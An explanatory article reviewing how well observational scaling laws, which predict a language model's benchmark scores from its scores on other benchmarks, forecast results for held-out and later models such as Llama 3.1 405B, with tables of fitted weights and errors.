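# How well observational scaling laws have predicted later language models

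## How observational scaling laws turn known scores into forecasts

An observational scaling law is a formula that predicts a language model's score on one test from its scores on several others. Researchers fit the formula to published results for many existing models from different organisations, without training any themselves. It is called observational to distinguish it from the older compute scaling law, which predicts performance from the amount of computation used in training and usually requires researchers to train a series of models first.

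Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto introduced the approach in May 2024 in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They wanted to forecast results that are slow or expensive to collect, such as how well a model works as an agent taking many actions in a row, from its scores on the benchmarks (standard tests with fixed questions) that developers run on almost every model. They printed their fitted formulas in an appendix and promised to test them, without refitting, on models developed after May 2024. Anyone who has a later model's scores can repeat the test.

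### Why compute does not carry over between model families

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) used to train a model. Researchers usually estimate it by multiplying six by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and the number of tokens (the word fragments that make up the training text). Meta's Llama 2 7B has seven billion parameters and trained on two trillion tokens, so the estimate is 8.4 × 10²² FLOPs.

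A family is a group of models of different sizes that one developer trains by the same recipe. Within a family, error falls roughly along a straight line once both error and compute are on logarithmic scales:

log E ≈ a log C + b

Here E is the model's error, C is its training compute, and a and b are constants for that family. Benchmark scores range only from 0 to 100%, so to model them researchers replace the logarithm on the left with the inverse of the sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

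The constants in a scaling law are hard to estimate from existing models. According to *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, the models usually must share an architecture and a training distribution, and differ only in parameter count and training size. Most open families come in three to five sizes, which gives very few points for fitting a curve. Pooling several families gives more points, but they no longer lie on one curve. For example, BLOOM, a multilingual model with 176 billion parameters, and StarCoder2 15B, a model trained on program code, used almost the same training compute, about 3.87 × 10²³ FLOPs each. In the scores that Ruan and colleagues collected, BLOOM gets 31% on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, and StarCoder2 gets 51%. On HellaSwag, which asks for the sensible ending to a short passage, BLOOM gets 76% and StarCoder2 gets 64%. A formula with compute as its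 only input would predict nearly the same score for both models on each test.

David Owen made the main earlier attempt to forecast benchmark scores across model families from compute, in a January 2024 paper for the research group Epoch AI. The group's summary, *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023), covers 36 model sizes from 11 architectures, spread over five orders of magnitude of compute. Owen first used an existing scaling law to estimate each model's loss, the error it makes when predicting text, from its size and quantity of training data. He then converted that loss into the compute that a model with the ideal balance of size and data would need to reach it. This corrects for models that are too large or too small for their data, but it does not account for better data or a better training recipe, because its only inputs are model size and quantity of data.

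He fitted sigmoid curves to these points and back-tested them by hiding the models furthest along the curve and predicting their scores from the rest. For benchmarks that average over many tasks, the mean absolute error was 6 percentage points when he extrapolated across one order of magnitude of compute, and it grew as he extrapolated further. Forecasts for single tasks were worse. Over half had less than 10% error, but a minority had much larger errors, especially for tasks scored by multiple choice. The fits also needed data from models that had already made some progress, since data from weak models alone did little to predict a steep rise.

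There are other ways around the family problem. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) predicts the benchmark scores of 92 base models from their architecture and training data as well as their scale. A base model has only been pretrained, without the further training to follow instructions that an instruction-tuned model gets. Ruan and colleagues instead dropped compute as an input.

### From a table of scores to a formula

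The researchers started with a table of scores that had one row per model and one column per benchmark. It covered 77 base models from 21 families and eight input benchmarks. Less than 1% of the scores were missing, including the ARC-C scores of both Llama 3 models, and they estimated these from each model's other scores.

A formula fitted to a few dozen models can't safely use eight separate scores per model. But a model that does well on one benchmark tends to do well on the rest, so principal component analysis can summarize the scores with fewer numbers. It finds the weighted sum of the eight scores along which the models differ most, then the weighted sum at right angles to the first that captures most of the remaining differences, and so on. Each weighted sum is a capability component. Ruan and colleagues kept the first three components, which together account for 96.7% of the variance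 in the scores. The first alone accounts for nearly 80%. In a parallel analysis of instruction-tuned models, which used seven benchmarks and left out XWinograd, three components accounted for 98.6%.

These are the weights for the base models:

| Input benchmark | What it tests | Component 1 | Component 2 | Component 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | academic knowledge | 0.45 | 0.12 | −0.32 |
| ARC-C | school science questions | 0.34 | −0.30 | 0.04 |
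| HellaSwag | sensible endings to passages | 0.38 | −0.62 | 0.10 |
| Winogrande | what a pronoun refers to | 0.24 | −0.30 | 0.00 |
| TruthfulQA | avoiding common falsehoods | 0.08 | 0.19 | −0.27 |
| GSM8K | school mathematics problems | 0.55 | 0.43 | −0.35 |
| XWinograd | pronoun questions in several languages | 0.21 | −0.19 | 0.09 |
| HumanEval | writing short programs | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.83 |

The researchers call the three components general, reasoning and programming capability. The first label fits well enough, because every benchmark has a positive weight in that component. The second fits less well, because that component measures performance on mathematics and code relative to common-sense tests, so a strong HellaSwag score lowers it. The weights also depend on how widely the models' scores vary on each benchmark, because the researchers centred the scores without rescaling them. TruthfulQA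 barely counts in the first component because all 77 models score between about 30% and 60% on it.

Within each model family, the first component rises almost linearly with the logarithm of compute (R² above 0.9), but the slopes differ. A tenfold increase in compute adds 0.52 to the first component in the Llama 2 family and 0.13 in OPT, an older family from Meta. Efficiency does not explain all of that gap, because the OPT models are mostly much smaller and all eight score near 25% on MMLU, the score expected from guessing on a four-option test. One of the most heavily weighted inputs to the component therefore barely changes across the OPT family. The second component tracks compute less reliably, with an R² of 0.08 for Qwen1.5 and zero for Falcon.

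The forecast itself comes from a regression:

E = hσ(βᵀS + α)

E is the model's error on the target benchmark, from 0 to 1. S is the list of the model's three component scores, β is a list of three weights, and βᵀS is the sum of each score multiplied by its weight. The constant α shifts the curve left or right. σ is the sigmoid, and h, a number between 0.8 and 1, is the highest error the curve can reach, which allows for a model that gets a few answers right by guessing. In most of the fits h came out at 1. In practice the researchers fitted accuracy, Y = 1 − E, so the formula becomes Y = (1 − h) + hσ(X), where X is again a weighted sum of the component scores plus a constant.

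Each target benchmark needs five numbers, fitted by least squares. Because each component is a weighted sum of benchmark scores, the formula can also be written with one weight per input benchmark, and the registered coefficients are also given in that form.

Because the curve is S-shaped, the same error in X changes the predicted accuracy more in the middle of the curve than near the floor. Predicted accuracy is 50% when X is 0 and 73% when X is 1, a difference of 23 points, but it rises only from 1.8% to 4.7% when X goes from −4 to −3. A small forecast error on a benchmark where every model still scores close to zero is therefore weak evidence that the formula is right.

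Most of the published charts have an axis marked in Llama-2-equivalent compute. Ruan and colleagues fit a straight line between log compute and X for the three Llama 2 models, then used it to calculate how much compute a Llama 2 model would need to reach a given model's X. This conversion changes the axis labels but not the forecast.

### What the formula needs before it can forecast anything

The formula predicts one of a finished model's scores from its other scores. It can't forecast the score of a model that nobody has trained yet, or whose developer has not released its benchmark results, unless someone first forecasts those other scores. That would require estimating how the new family converts compute into each component, which varies between families and which nobody knows before the family exists. Any error in those forecasts would pass through the regression and add to its own error.

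Although the axis is labelled in compute, the predictions rest on standard benchmark scores instead of training FLOPs, as Ruan and colleagues clarified in their paper in July 2024. Owen's compute-based method, whatever its errors, can be used to forecast the performance of models that do not yet exist. For example, Epoch AI extrapolated that performance on BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied tasks, could pass the human level of 80% at around 6 × 10²⁵ FLOPs. An observational scaling law could not have produced that forecast because it needs a model's benchmark scores, and a good record for such laws does not help anyone predict when a given ability will arrive.

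A developer who has run the cheap tests on a model can use an observational law to estimate its result on an expensive one. The designer of a new benchmark can test some models and estimate how the others will do. In a forecast from an observational law, researchers fix the coefficients before a model comes out, but they still have to measure the inputs afterwards.

The forecast depends on the input scores measuring the same thing for the new model as for the old ones. If benchmark questions have leaked into a model's training text, its input scores rise without a matching rise in ability, and the formula's prediction is too high. Ruan and colleagues say their assumptions leave this out. They also didn't measure all models the same way. They ran open models under one protocol, but for proprietary models such as OpenAI's GPT-4 they took nearly all the input scores from the developers' own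 reports and measured only HumanEval themselves.

The 97% figure describes only how well three components summarise the eight input benchmarks, and a target benchmark may depend on an ability that none of the eight measures. Ruan and colleagues suggest this explains the poor match on one of their own tasks, converting text to phonetic script.

### Measuring a miss

The residual is the measured score minus the predicted score, in percentage points, so a positive residual means the model did better than predicted. If the formula predicts 40% and the model scores 52%, the residual is +12.

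Ruan and colleagues instead report mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared residuals on a 0-to-1 scale. Its square root gives the size of a typical miss, which is 5 points for an MSE of 0.0025 and 10 points for an MSE of 0.01. Squaring gives large misses extra weight and discards their sign, so a formula whose errors scatter evenly around the truth can have the same MSE as one that predicts too low a score for every new model. Consistently low predictions matter more for judging forecasts, because they suggest that the relation between the benchmarks has shifted since the fit.

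A forecast is within error if the measured score falls inside the published 95% interval. Ruan and colleagues computed such intervals for a few representative tasks and found the observed scores inside them, though the intervals could be wider where few of the fitted models scored above guessing. Where there is no interval, as with the registered formulas, a miss of at most 5 points counts as within error. That threshold is a convention with no statistical basis, though it is a little stricter than the 6-point average miss in Owen's back-test.

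### Four kinds of test

People have tested scaling laws in four ways, and a pass in one does not carry over to the others.

The most common way to test these forecasts is to fit the formula on weaker existing models and predict the scores of stronger ones. Ruan and colleagues fitted it on models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B. Compute figures are unavailable for proprietary models, so for their two agent benchmarks they held out the top tenth of models by score. They also derived the components from the fitted models alone, to keep information about the held-out models out of the fit. Choices that researchers make after seeing all the results can still influence a held-out test. Ruan and colleagues chose three components partly because that number gave the best predictions in most of their experiments. For GSM8K problems where the model writes out its reasoning, they report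 a held-out MSE of 0.0047 with three components and 0.028 with four, or typical misses of about 7 and 17 percentage points. On arithmetic tasks they also lowered the compute cutoff to a quarter of its usual value, after finding that the usual cutoff left too many near-perfect models in the fit and made the prediction trivial.

A test on later models removes most of that freedom because the formula is already fixed when the models come out. Once someone measures their inputs, the prediction follows mechanically. The forecasts registered in May 2024 are tests of this kind. However, there are few such models, and the people who score them still choose which to include.

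One way to test the forecasting procedure is to apply it to new benchmarks. Ruan and colleagues did this with three sets of tasks from the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models: GPQA (graduate-level science questions), the hardest problems in the MATH mathematics set, and BBH (a selection of difficult reasoning tasks). They left out tests on which open models had made no real progress, and also MMLU-Pro, which they judged too easy to predict from the inputs. GPQA and MATH had no registered formulas, so they fitted new ones. Success on those two benchmarks supports the procedure but doesn't show whether an old formula still works for new models.

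The remaining kind of test covers later periods. Researchers collect results for thousands of models, fit a formula to those from before a cutoff date, and check it against those from after. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* does this with about 5,000 existing and 2,000 new evaluation results. It predicts the upper edge of the scores that models reach at a given training compute. Because its input is compute, a good result does not show that formulas built on capability components work. This kind of test uses far more data than the registered forecasts, which makes drift over time easier to see.

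### Which models were in which set

The table sorts the base models by the date of each family's paper or release. The columns show which model sizes are in the 47-model fit and the 30-model held-out set, and which models are in the 20-model set that Ruan and colleagues collected up to 1 September 2024.

| Family | Paper or release | Fitted (47) | Held out (30) | Later set (20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
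| XGLM | Dec 2021 | 564M, 1.7B, 4.5B, 7.5B | – | – |
| GPT-Neo/J | Apr 2022 | 125M, 1.3B, 2.7B, 6B, 20B | – | – |
| OPT | May 2022 | 125M, 350M, 1.3B, 2.7B, 6.7B, 13B, 30B, 66B | – | – |
| BLOOM | Nov 2022 | 560M, 1.1B, 3B, 7.1B | 176B | – |
| Llama | Feb 2023 | 7B, 13B | 30B, 65B | – |
| Pythia | 2023 | 70M, 160M, 410M, 1B, 1.4B, 2.8B, 6.9B, 12B | – | – |
| MPT | 2023 | 7B | 30B | – |
| StarCoder | May 2023 | 1B, 3B, 7B | 15.5B | – |
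| Llama 2 | Jul 2023 | 7B | 13B, 70B | – |
| CodeLlama | Aug 2023 | – | 7B, 13B, 34B, 70B | – |
| Phi | Sep 2023 | Phi-1.5, Phi-2 | – | – |
| Qwen | Sep 2023 | – | 7B, 14B, 72B | – |
| Mistral | Oct 2023 | – | 7B | – |
| Falcon | Nov 2023 | 1B, 7B | 40B, 180B | – |
| Mixtral | Jan 2024 | – | 8x7B | – |
| DeepSeek-Coder | Jan 2024 | 1.3B, 6.7B | 33B | – |
| Qwen1.5 | early 2024 | 0.5B, 1.8B, 4B | 7B, 14B, 32B, 72B | – |
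| StarCoder2 | Feb 2024 | 3B | 7B, 15B | – |
| Gemma | Mar 2024 | 2B | 7B | – |
| Yi | Mar 2024 | – | 6B, 34B | – |
| Jamba | Mar 2024 | – | – | yes |
| Llama 3 | Apr 2024 | – | 8B, 70B | – |
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | – | – | yes |
| Yi-1.5 | May 2024 | – | – | yes |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | Jun 2024 | – | – | yes |
| Qwen2 | Jul 2024 | – | – | yes, including 72B |
| Llama 3.1 | Jul 2024 | – | – | yes, including 405B |
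| Gemma 2 | Aug 2024 | – | – | yes |

The models are divided into fitted and held-out columns by compute, not release date. Gemma 2B, from March 2024, is in the fit, while Llama 30B, which is a year older, is held out. The held-out models are only approximately "stronger", since they include BLOOM 176B, which scores 31% on MMLU. Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B have no compute estimate, and the total of 30 is correct only if both are counted as held out.

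The Llama 3 results are the ones most easily mistaken for forecasts. Raschka, in *Noteworthy AI Research Papers of 2024 (Part Two)*, dates the 8B and 70B models to April 2024 and Llama 3.1 to July. The two Llama 3 models were not used in the fit, but Meta had already released them when the formulas were published, and the researchers had their scores. A good prediction for Llama 3 is therefore a held-out result rather than a forecast of a later model, while a prediction for Llama 3.1 does count as a forecast.

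Ruan and colleagues describe the later set as 20 models released after May 2024, from eight families, seven of which they name. However, Jamba's paper dates from March 2024, and DeepSeek-V2's appeared in May, a few days before the registration. Neither model was used to fit the formulas, but both came out before the forecasts.

The table covers only base models. The separate collection of instruction-tuned models, which Ruan and colleagues used for the agent formulas, stops at GPT-4 and Claude 2.

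## Tests on stronger models that already existed

Ruan and colleagues first tested their method on models that were already public. They fitted each formula on the 47 base models at or below the compute cutoff (8.4 × 10²² FLOPs) and predicted the scores of the other 30. For comparison, they fitted the same S-shaped curve with either training compute or model size (the number of parameters) as the only input, instead of the three capability components.

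The table gives the mean squared error on the held-out models, followed by its square root, the typical miss in percentage points. All of these models existed in May 2024. The main charts in the later version of the paper also include models released after that date, so some of the errors there are different.

| Target | Cutoff (FLOPs) | Components | Training compute | Model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
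| Word unscrambling | 8.4 × 10²² | 0.0026 (5) | 0.013 (11) | 0.075 (27) |
| Persian question answering | 8.4 × 10²² | 0.0015 (4) | 0.0095 (10) | 0.027 (16) |
| 3-digit subtraction | 2.1 × 10²² | 0.017 (13) | 0.075 (27) | 0.52 (72) |
| 2-digit multiplication | 2.1 × 10²² | 0.012 (11) | 0.11 (33) | 0.28 (53) |
| 3-digit addition | 2.1 × 10²² | 0.030 (17) | 0.073 (27) | 0.58 (76) |
| 2-digit addition | 2.1 × 10²² | 0.0041 (6) | 0.048 (22) | 0.32 (57) |
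| Phonetic transliteration | 8.4 × 10²² | 0.096 (31) | 0.42 (65) | 0.092 (30) |
| GSM8K, plain prompting | 8.4 × 10²² | 0.00073 (3) | 0.0037 (6) | 0.013 (11) |
| GSM8K, chain of thought | 8.4 × 10²² | 0.0047 (7) | 0.037 (19) | 0.19 (44) |
| GSM8K, self-consistency | 8.4 × 10²² | 0.0056 (7) | 0.038 (19) | 0.22 (47) |
| BBH, plain prompting | 8.4 × 10²² | 0.0030 (5) | 0.0065 (8) | 0.037 (19) |
| BBH, chain of thought | 8.4 × 10²² | 0.0097 (10) | 0.0033 (6) | 0.11 (33) |

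Of the three predictors, the components gave the smallest error on ten of the twelve targets, but they were not always precise. Their typical error was clearly below 5 points only for Persian question answering and for GSM8K with plain prompting, and it was above 10 points on four targets.

The errors are also based on different numbers of models. The charts for the first seven targets omit Mistral, Mixtral and three families of code models, which leaves 16 of the 21 families and, at the usual cutoff, at most 21 of the 30 held-out models. On GSM8K and BBH, the training compute column omits Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B.

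### Tasks that small models could not do

The first seven targets are BIG-Bench tasks that Jason Wei and colleagues described in 2022 as emergent, meaning that small models score near chance and larger ones suddenly do much better. Ruan and colleagues suspected that the earlier studies had tested too few models. With five models spread over many orders of magnitude of compute, a smooth but steep curve looks like a jump.

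On word unscrambling, where the model must rearrange letters into a word, the formula missed by about 1 point on the models used to fit it and 5 points on the held-out models. For Persian question answering, the first version of the paper reports a held-out error of 0.0023, and the later version reports 0.0015. Both correspond to a typical miss of under 5 points.

How impressive that is depends on how much there was to predict. The model-size curve for Persian question answering predicts almost zero for every model, so its error of 0.027 is the same as that of a forecast that no model can do the task. Such a forecast misses by 16 points, and using the components reduces the miss to 4.

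Ruan and colleagues made the arithmetic test harder in two ways. They used a lower compute cutoff, which keeps most near-perfect models out of the fit. Going by the compute figures in their model list, this leaves 29 models to fit and 36 to predict, with every Llama model among the 36. They also dropped GSM8K from the inputs, because its word problems may contain the same sums and a GSM8K score would reveal part of the answer.

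With these restrictions, predictions from the components were off by 13 points on 3-digit subtraction and 11 on 2-digit multiplication, less than half the error of predictions from training compute in each case. But the subtraction formula gives its largest weight, 34.27, to XWinograd, a pronoun test in several languages, and a negative weight, −7.96, to Winogrande, the English pronoun test. In the middle of the curve, one extra point on XWinograd raises the predicted subtraction score by almost 9 points. This is strange because pronouns are unlikely to have much to do with subtraction. Twenty-nine models are probably too few to separate the effects of the different inputs, and the fitted weights happen to put those models in the right order.

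The result for subtraction also depends on the cutoff. At the usual cutoff, training compute predicted subtraction far better than the components did, with an error of 0.0028 against 0.031 (5 points against 18). Ruan and colleagues write that the components still predict better at that cutoff, but this is true only for the other three arithmetic tasks.

The clearest failure was on converting English text to the International Phonetic Alphabet, a task scored by BLEU, which measures how closely the output overlaps with a reference text. Predictions from the components were off by 31 points, no better than those from model size. Training compute did worse because its fitted curve rises almost vertically just above the cutoff and predicts a near-perfect score for every model with more than about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOPs. Ruan and colleagues call their result a reasonable forecast of the emergence, while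 granting that it does not match the trend exactly. A 31-point miss is too large to call reasonable, even if the curve does rise.

### School mathematics with and without written reasoning

Ruan and colleagues used GSM8K to test whether results from weak models can predict how much a prompting technique will help strong ones. They compared three ways of asking the same questions. In plain prompting, the model sees a few example questions with their answers and replies directly. In chain-of-thought prompting, it sees eight worked examples and writes out its reasoning before it answers. In self-consistency, it produces five separate chains of reasoning, and the final answer combines the five results. GSM8K could not also be an input, so they computed the components from the other seven benchmarks.

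The fitted curves predict that chain of thought helps strong models much more than weak ones. For a model about as capable as Llama 2 7B, they predict 6% with plain prompting and 17% with chain of thought. For one as capable as Llama 2 70B, they predict 17% and 61%. Self-consistency adds much less, and its benefit grows more slowly. For the held-out models, the predictions were typically off by 3 points for plain prompting and 7 points for the two methods that use chain of thought.

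The baselines look poor partly because the data used to fit them had little trend to extrapolate. The model-size curve for chain of thought rises only from 8% at one billion parameters to 10% at 70 billion, so it predicts that strong models will do barely better than weak ones, a prediction that is easy to beat. The Phi models, which Microsoft trained on synthetic text, are probably part of the reason. Phi-2 used about a quarter of Llama 2 7B's training compute but scores 58% on MMLU against Llama's 44%, and models like it flatten any curve fitted only to compute or size. Training compute is the stronger baseline, but its errors on GSM8K were still two to three times those of the components.

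On BBH with chain of thought, training compute predicted scores better than the components did, with a typical error of 6 points rather than 10. Ruan and colleagues were surprised that compute did so well and suggest that averaging over many tasks removes noise. Owen's back-tests showed the same pattern. The components may therefore have less of an advantage on broad benchmarks, which are often the ones people want to forecast.

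### GPT-4 and Claude 2 as agents

AgentBench and AgentBoard are collections of tasks in which a model has to act over many rounds. Ruan and colleagues took overall scores from each benchmark's public leaderboard, using the weighted average over all tasks for AgentBench and the average success rate for AgentBoard. They held out the top tenth of models, which were GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench and GPT-4 on AgentBoard. They had no compute figures for these models, so they could not compare against a compute curve. The held-out models scored more than 10 points above the models used in the fit.

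The mean squared error on AgentBench was 0.00022, a typical miss of 1.5 points. On AgentBoard, where GPT-4 was the only held-out model, it was 0.0036, a miss of 6 points.

These tests are very small. Three held-out scores, two of them from versions of GPT-4, support the claim that agent performance is predictable from ordinary benchmarks. The AgentBoard chart shows nine model series, including GPT-4, and the formula has five adjustable numbers. The researchers also estimated Claude 2's HellaSwag and Winogrande scores from its other results, because neither was published. This matters little for AgentBench, where the formula gives those two tests low weights and relies mainly on HumanEval (weight 2.63) and MMLU (2.34).

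After reviewers raised questions, Ruan and colleagues ran a harder test on AgentBench, with an 80/20 split that left fewer strong models in the fit. The error rose to 0.0058, a typical miss of about 8 points, five times the earlier 1.5 points. They report that the forecast underestimated the held-out models "to some extent". The earlier result therefore depended on including models not far below GPT-4 in the fit.

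### How far the results depend on the set-up

The number of components greatly affects the accuracy of the predictions. Ruan and colleagues repeated nine of the tests with one to four components, and three gave the smallest error on seven of them. Two components did better on GSM8K with plain prompting and on AgentBoard, where the prediction for GPT-4 would have missed by under 4 points instead of 6. On subtraction, predictions from one or two components missed by 60 points, more than twice the miss from training compute. Adding a fourth component often made predictions worse. On AgentBoard, it cut the error on the fitted models to a third but more than doubled the miss on GPT-4, to 13 points, because the formula had too many adjustable numbers for its data.

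In a second check, the researchers varied the share of held-out models from 60% down to 5% and measured the area under the resulting error curve, so a method does well only if its error is low across many splits. On the three GSM8K targets, the area for the components was between about a fifth and a thirtieth of the area for training compute. On the four main BIG-Bench tasks, they ran the check twice, once moving a compute cutoff and once moving a cutoff on the task score. They report a much lower area for the components in seven of the eight comparisons, but one of the seven is nearly a tie, with 0.0116 for the components and 0.0118 for compute on word unscrambling with a score cutoff. The exception is Persian question answering with a compute cutoff, where the components had about twice the area of training compute. The 4-point miss in the table therefore comes from one favourable split,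 and the formula did much worse when it was fitted to fewer or weaker models.

Which models are in the fit matters even more than how many. Evaluating dozens of models is expensive, so the researchers looked for a smaller set that would predict as well, choosing whole model families by a rule from the statistics of experimental design. The typical error on GSM8K with chain of thought was 11 points with 12 models chosen this way, against 7 with all 47. The researchers say this maintains the overall accuracy, which overstates the result. The error was 23 points with 12 models picked at random, and 40 points with 20 picked at random. Each random result comes from a single draw, so the exact figures mean little, but they show how badly an observational law can predict when someone fits it to whatever models are at hand.

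Published 95% intervals are available only for word unscrambling, Persian question answering, 2-digit multiplication and GSM8K with chain of thought. The observed scores fall inside them, but this is weaker evidence for the formula on multiplication, where the typical miss was 11 points and only a wide interval could contain it. Because there are no published intervals for phonetic transliteration, 3-digit addition or either agent benchmark, they can't be used to check whether the formula's stated uncertainty would have been wide enough to include its largest misses.

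The last test used the older method of fitting compute curves within a single family. For Qwen1.5, which comes in seven sizes, the curve predicted word unscrambling to within about 2 points, better than the observational formula did across families. It missed by 7 points on Persian question answering, where Qwen1.5 models score only about 20% or less. For OPT, which comes in eight sizes, the curve missed by 3 points on multiplication and 6 on subtraction, where no OPT model scores above about 8%. Ruan and colleagues conclude that this method needs at least five models in a family and that its success still varies with the task. Pooling families therefore mainly improves reliability, since a good compute curve within one family can be more accurate.

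### What a split by strength can test

These tests are good evidence about how well the laws extrapolate from weaker models to stronger ones. A formula fitted to models that mostly fail at a task can often predict the point at which better models start to succeed, usually more accurately than predictions based on compute. This is already useful to a benchmark designer with a limited budget.

However, 17 of the 30 held-out models have smaller versions in the fit. For example, Llama 2 13B and 70B were held out, but the 7B model was included. Models in the same family share a developer and most of their training recipe, so the relation between their benchmark scores is likely to be similar too. The other 13 held-out models come from families that were not in the fit, but they date from the same period as the rest.

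Splitting models by strength can't show what happens when training methods change. That requires data from different dates, like the data in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. Ruan and colleagues also tested only simple prompting and basic agent set-ups, and they say they did not cover fine-tuning or heavier computation at answer time.

The researchers also made their choices while they could see the held-out scores. On subtraction, using either fewer components or the usual cutoff makes training compute the better predictor, so the size of the reported advantage depends partly on those choices.

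## Forecasts registered in May 2024 and scored on 20 later models

To guard against making choices after seeing the results, Ruan and colleagues published eleven fitted formulas in an appendix to the first version of their paper, in May 2024, and described them as a registration of their predictions for future models. They promised to report how the predictions had done after four months. They collected new models until 1 September and published the scores in the paper's third version on 25 September.

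Four of the formulas predict scores on the BIG-Bench tasks of word unscrambling, Persian question answering, 3-digit subtraction and 2-digit multiplication. Three predict GSM8K scores, one for each way of prompting, and two predict BBH scores, with and without chain of thought. The other two predict overall scores on AgentBench and AgentBoard. The list leaves out the three extra BIG-Bench tasks from the appendix, including phonetic transliteration, where the least accurate formula missed by 31 points. For those three tasks, the researchers published the fitted curves but not the weights that turn benchmark scores into a position on each curve, so the paper alone doesn't give enough information to apply the formulas to a new model.

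The researchers fixed the formulas and a date in advance, but not which new models to include or how large an error would count as a failure. The registered formulas also came without intervals. When the results appeared, readers could judge them only against the compute baseline and the researchers' own description.

### How much the formulas changed before the scoring

The formulas in the third version, from September, are nearly the same as those registered in May, but their units differ. In July the researchers switched their charts from natural logarithms to base 10, which multiplies every slope by 2.3. The slope for word unscrambling, for example, went from 0.87 to 2.00. After conversion, the curves for word unscrambling, subtraction and multiplication match the registered ones almost exactly. The curve for Persian question answering is slightly flatter, with a slope of 2.32 instead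 of 2.35, which lowers its forecasts by about two points at most.

The July version also contained a correction, listed in the change log as "minor numerical deviations after fixing a minor issue" with no explanation of the issue. It slightly changed the weights in the GSM8K and BBH formulas. The most noticeable change is in GSM8K with plain prompting, where the weight on the third component went from 0.25 to −0.36, but this makes almost no difference in practice. For Qwen1.5-72B, one of the strongest models in the original collection, the May formula predicts 23.8% and the corrected formula 23.3%. For the same model, the two versions of the other GSM8K and BBH formulas differ by less than half a point.

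The held-out errors changed more than the predictions did. The error fell from 0.0023 to 0.0015 on Persian question answering and from 0.0056 to 0.0047 on GSM8K with chain of thought, but rose from 0.00066 to 0.00073 on GSM8K with plain prompting. The correction may therefore have altered some of the measured scores as well as the formulas. None of these changes is large enough to affect a conclusion.

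Comparing the May and September versions also helps rule out an accidental refit. The example code in Ruan and colleagues' repository fits a formula to every model under a compute cutoff, so rerunning it on the enlarged collection would have added any new models under the cutoff to the fit. But on three of the four BIG-Bench tasks, the September curves match the May curves to about two decimal places, which would be unlikely if the fit had included extra models.

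### What the curves forecast for stronger models

The table shows what the corrected versions of the registered curves predict for models at three levels of capability. The first two columns are for models as capable as Llama 2 13B and Llama 2 70B. The third is for a model as capable as a hypothetical Llama 2 model trained with ten times the 70B model's compute.

| Target | Like Llama 2 13B | Like Llama 2 70B | Ten times Llama 2 70B |
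|---|---|---|---|
| Word unscrambling | 15% | 44% | 85% |
| Persian question answering | 3% | 16% | 66% |
| 3-digit subtraction | 96% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 2-digit multiplication | 60% | 89% | 99% |
| GSM8K, plain prompting | 8% | 17% | 38% |
| GSM8K, chain of thought | 26% | 61% | 92% |
| GSM8K, self-consistency | 28% | 66% | 95% |

Some of these forecasts are much easier to get right than others. The subtraction formula predicts a nearly perfect score for any model at least as strong as Llama 2 13B, so a good result on a strong new model is weak evidence for the formula. The multiplication forecast is only slightly harder to get right. Persian question answering is the hardest test, because the curve predicts a rise from 16% to 66% in a range where the original collection had few models and the fit had none. Word unscrambling and GSM8K with plain prompting are also hard to forecast,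 because strong new models fall on the steep part of the curve.

### The models in the test

The largest new model was Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, trained on about 15 trillion tokens with roughly 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOPs. That is about six times the compute of Llama 3 70B, the largest training run with known compute in the original collection, and more than 400 times the cutoff for the fit. This made the model a good test of whether the relation between the input benchmarks and the targets changed with scale.

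The new set also included model designs that were missing from the fit. Jamba combines the standard transformer with Mamba, another type of network. DeepSeek-V2 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. A formula based on benchmark scores should not depend on a model's internal design, and including these models tested that.

However, most of the families were not entirely new. Llama 3.1, Qwen2, Gemma 2, Yi-1.5 and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 all succeed families in the original collection. Llama 3.1 is an update of Llama 3, and the researchers had seen how well their method predicted Llama 3 before they registered the formulas. Forecasts for models from the same family also tend to miss in the same direction, so 20 models from eight families provide fewer than 20 independent tests. Jamba and DeepSeek-V2 came out shortly before the registration.

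Some charts may not include all eight families. Ruan and colleagues name Qwen2-72B as one of the strongest models in the test, but the main chart's legend lists only six new families, and Qwen2 is not one of them. The Qwen2 models may appear under an older Qwen label.

The forecasts also depend on measuring the inputs the same way for later models as for the original ones. The researchers took most of the original models' input scores from the Open LLM Leaderboard as of 6 May 2024. For models without results there, their repository includes instructions to follow the leaderboard's protocol and lists the exact version of the evaluation software for each group of benchmarks. This makes it less likely that a change in the software will be mistaken for a change in ability.

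### Results on the four BIG-Bench tasks

In the third version, Ruan and colleagues plot the new models as a separate group and write that their predictions "accurately extrapolate to new models", including Llama 3.1 405B. They give a single test error for each task, with no separate error for the 20 new models. That test error differs from the error on the older held-out models alone, so it apparently combines both groups.

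The combined figure still limits what the error for the later models could be, because an average over two groups must lie between the averages of the groups. The later models' own error must be higher than the combined figure if adding them raised the error, and lower if adding them reduced it. The last column of the table is derived this way. The table gives mean squared errors, with the typical miss in percentage points in brackets.

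| Target | Older held-out models | Older and later together | Training compute, together | Typical miss on later models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word unscrambling | 0.0026 (5) | 0.0040 (6) | 0.013 (11) | more than 6 |
| Persian question answering | 0.0015 (4) | 0.0032 (6) | 0.021 (14) | more than 5 |
| 3-digit subtraction | 0.017 (13) | 0.013 (11) | 0.063 (25) | less than 12 |
| 2-digit multiplication | 0.012 (11) | 0.0099 (10) | 0.12 (35) | less than 10 |

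A closer estimate requires knowing how many models each chart includes. If each chart includes all 20 new models and every older held-out model that could appear (21 for the language tasks and 36 for arithmetic), the typical error on the new models is 7 to 8 points on each of the four tasks. If only 15 of the new models are included, it is 6 to 8 points. The estimate for the subtraction task is the least certain, because rounding in the published errors could change it by several points.

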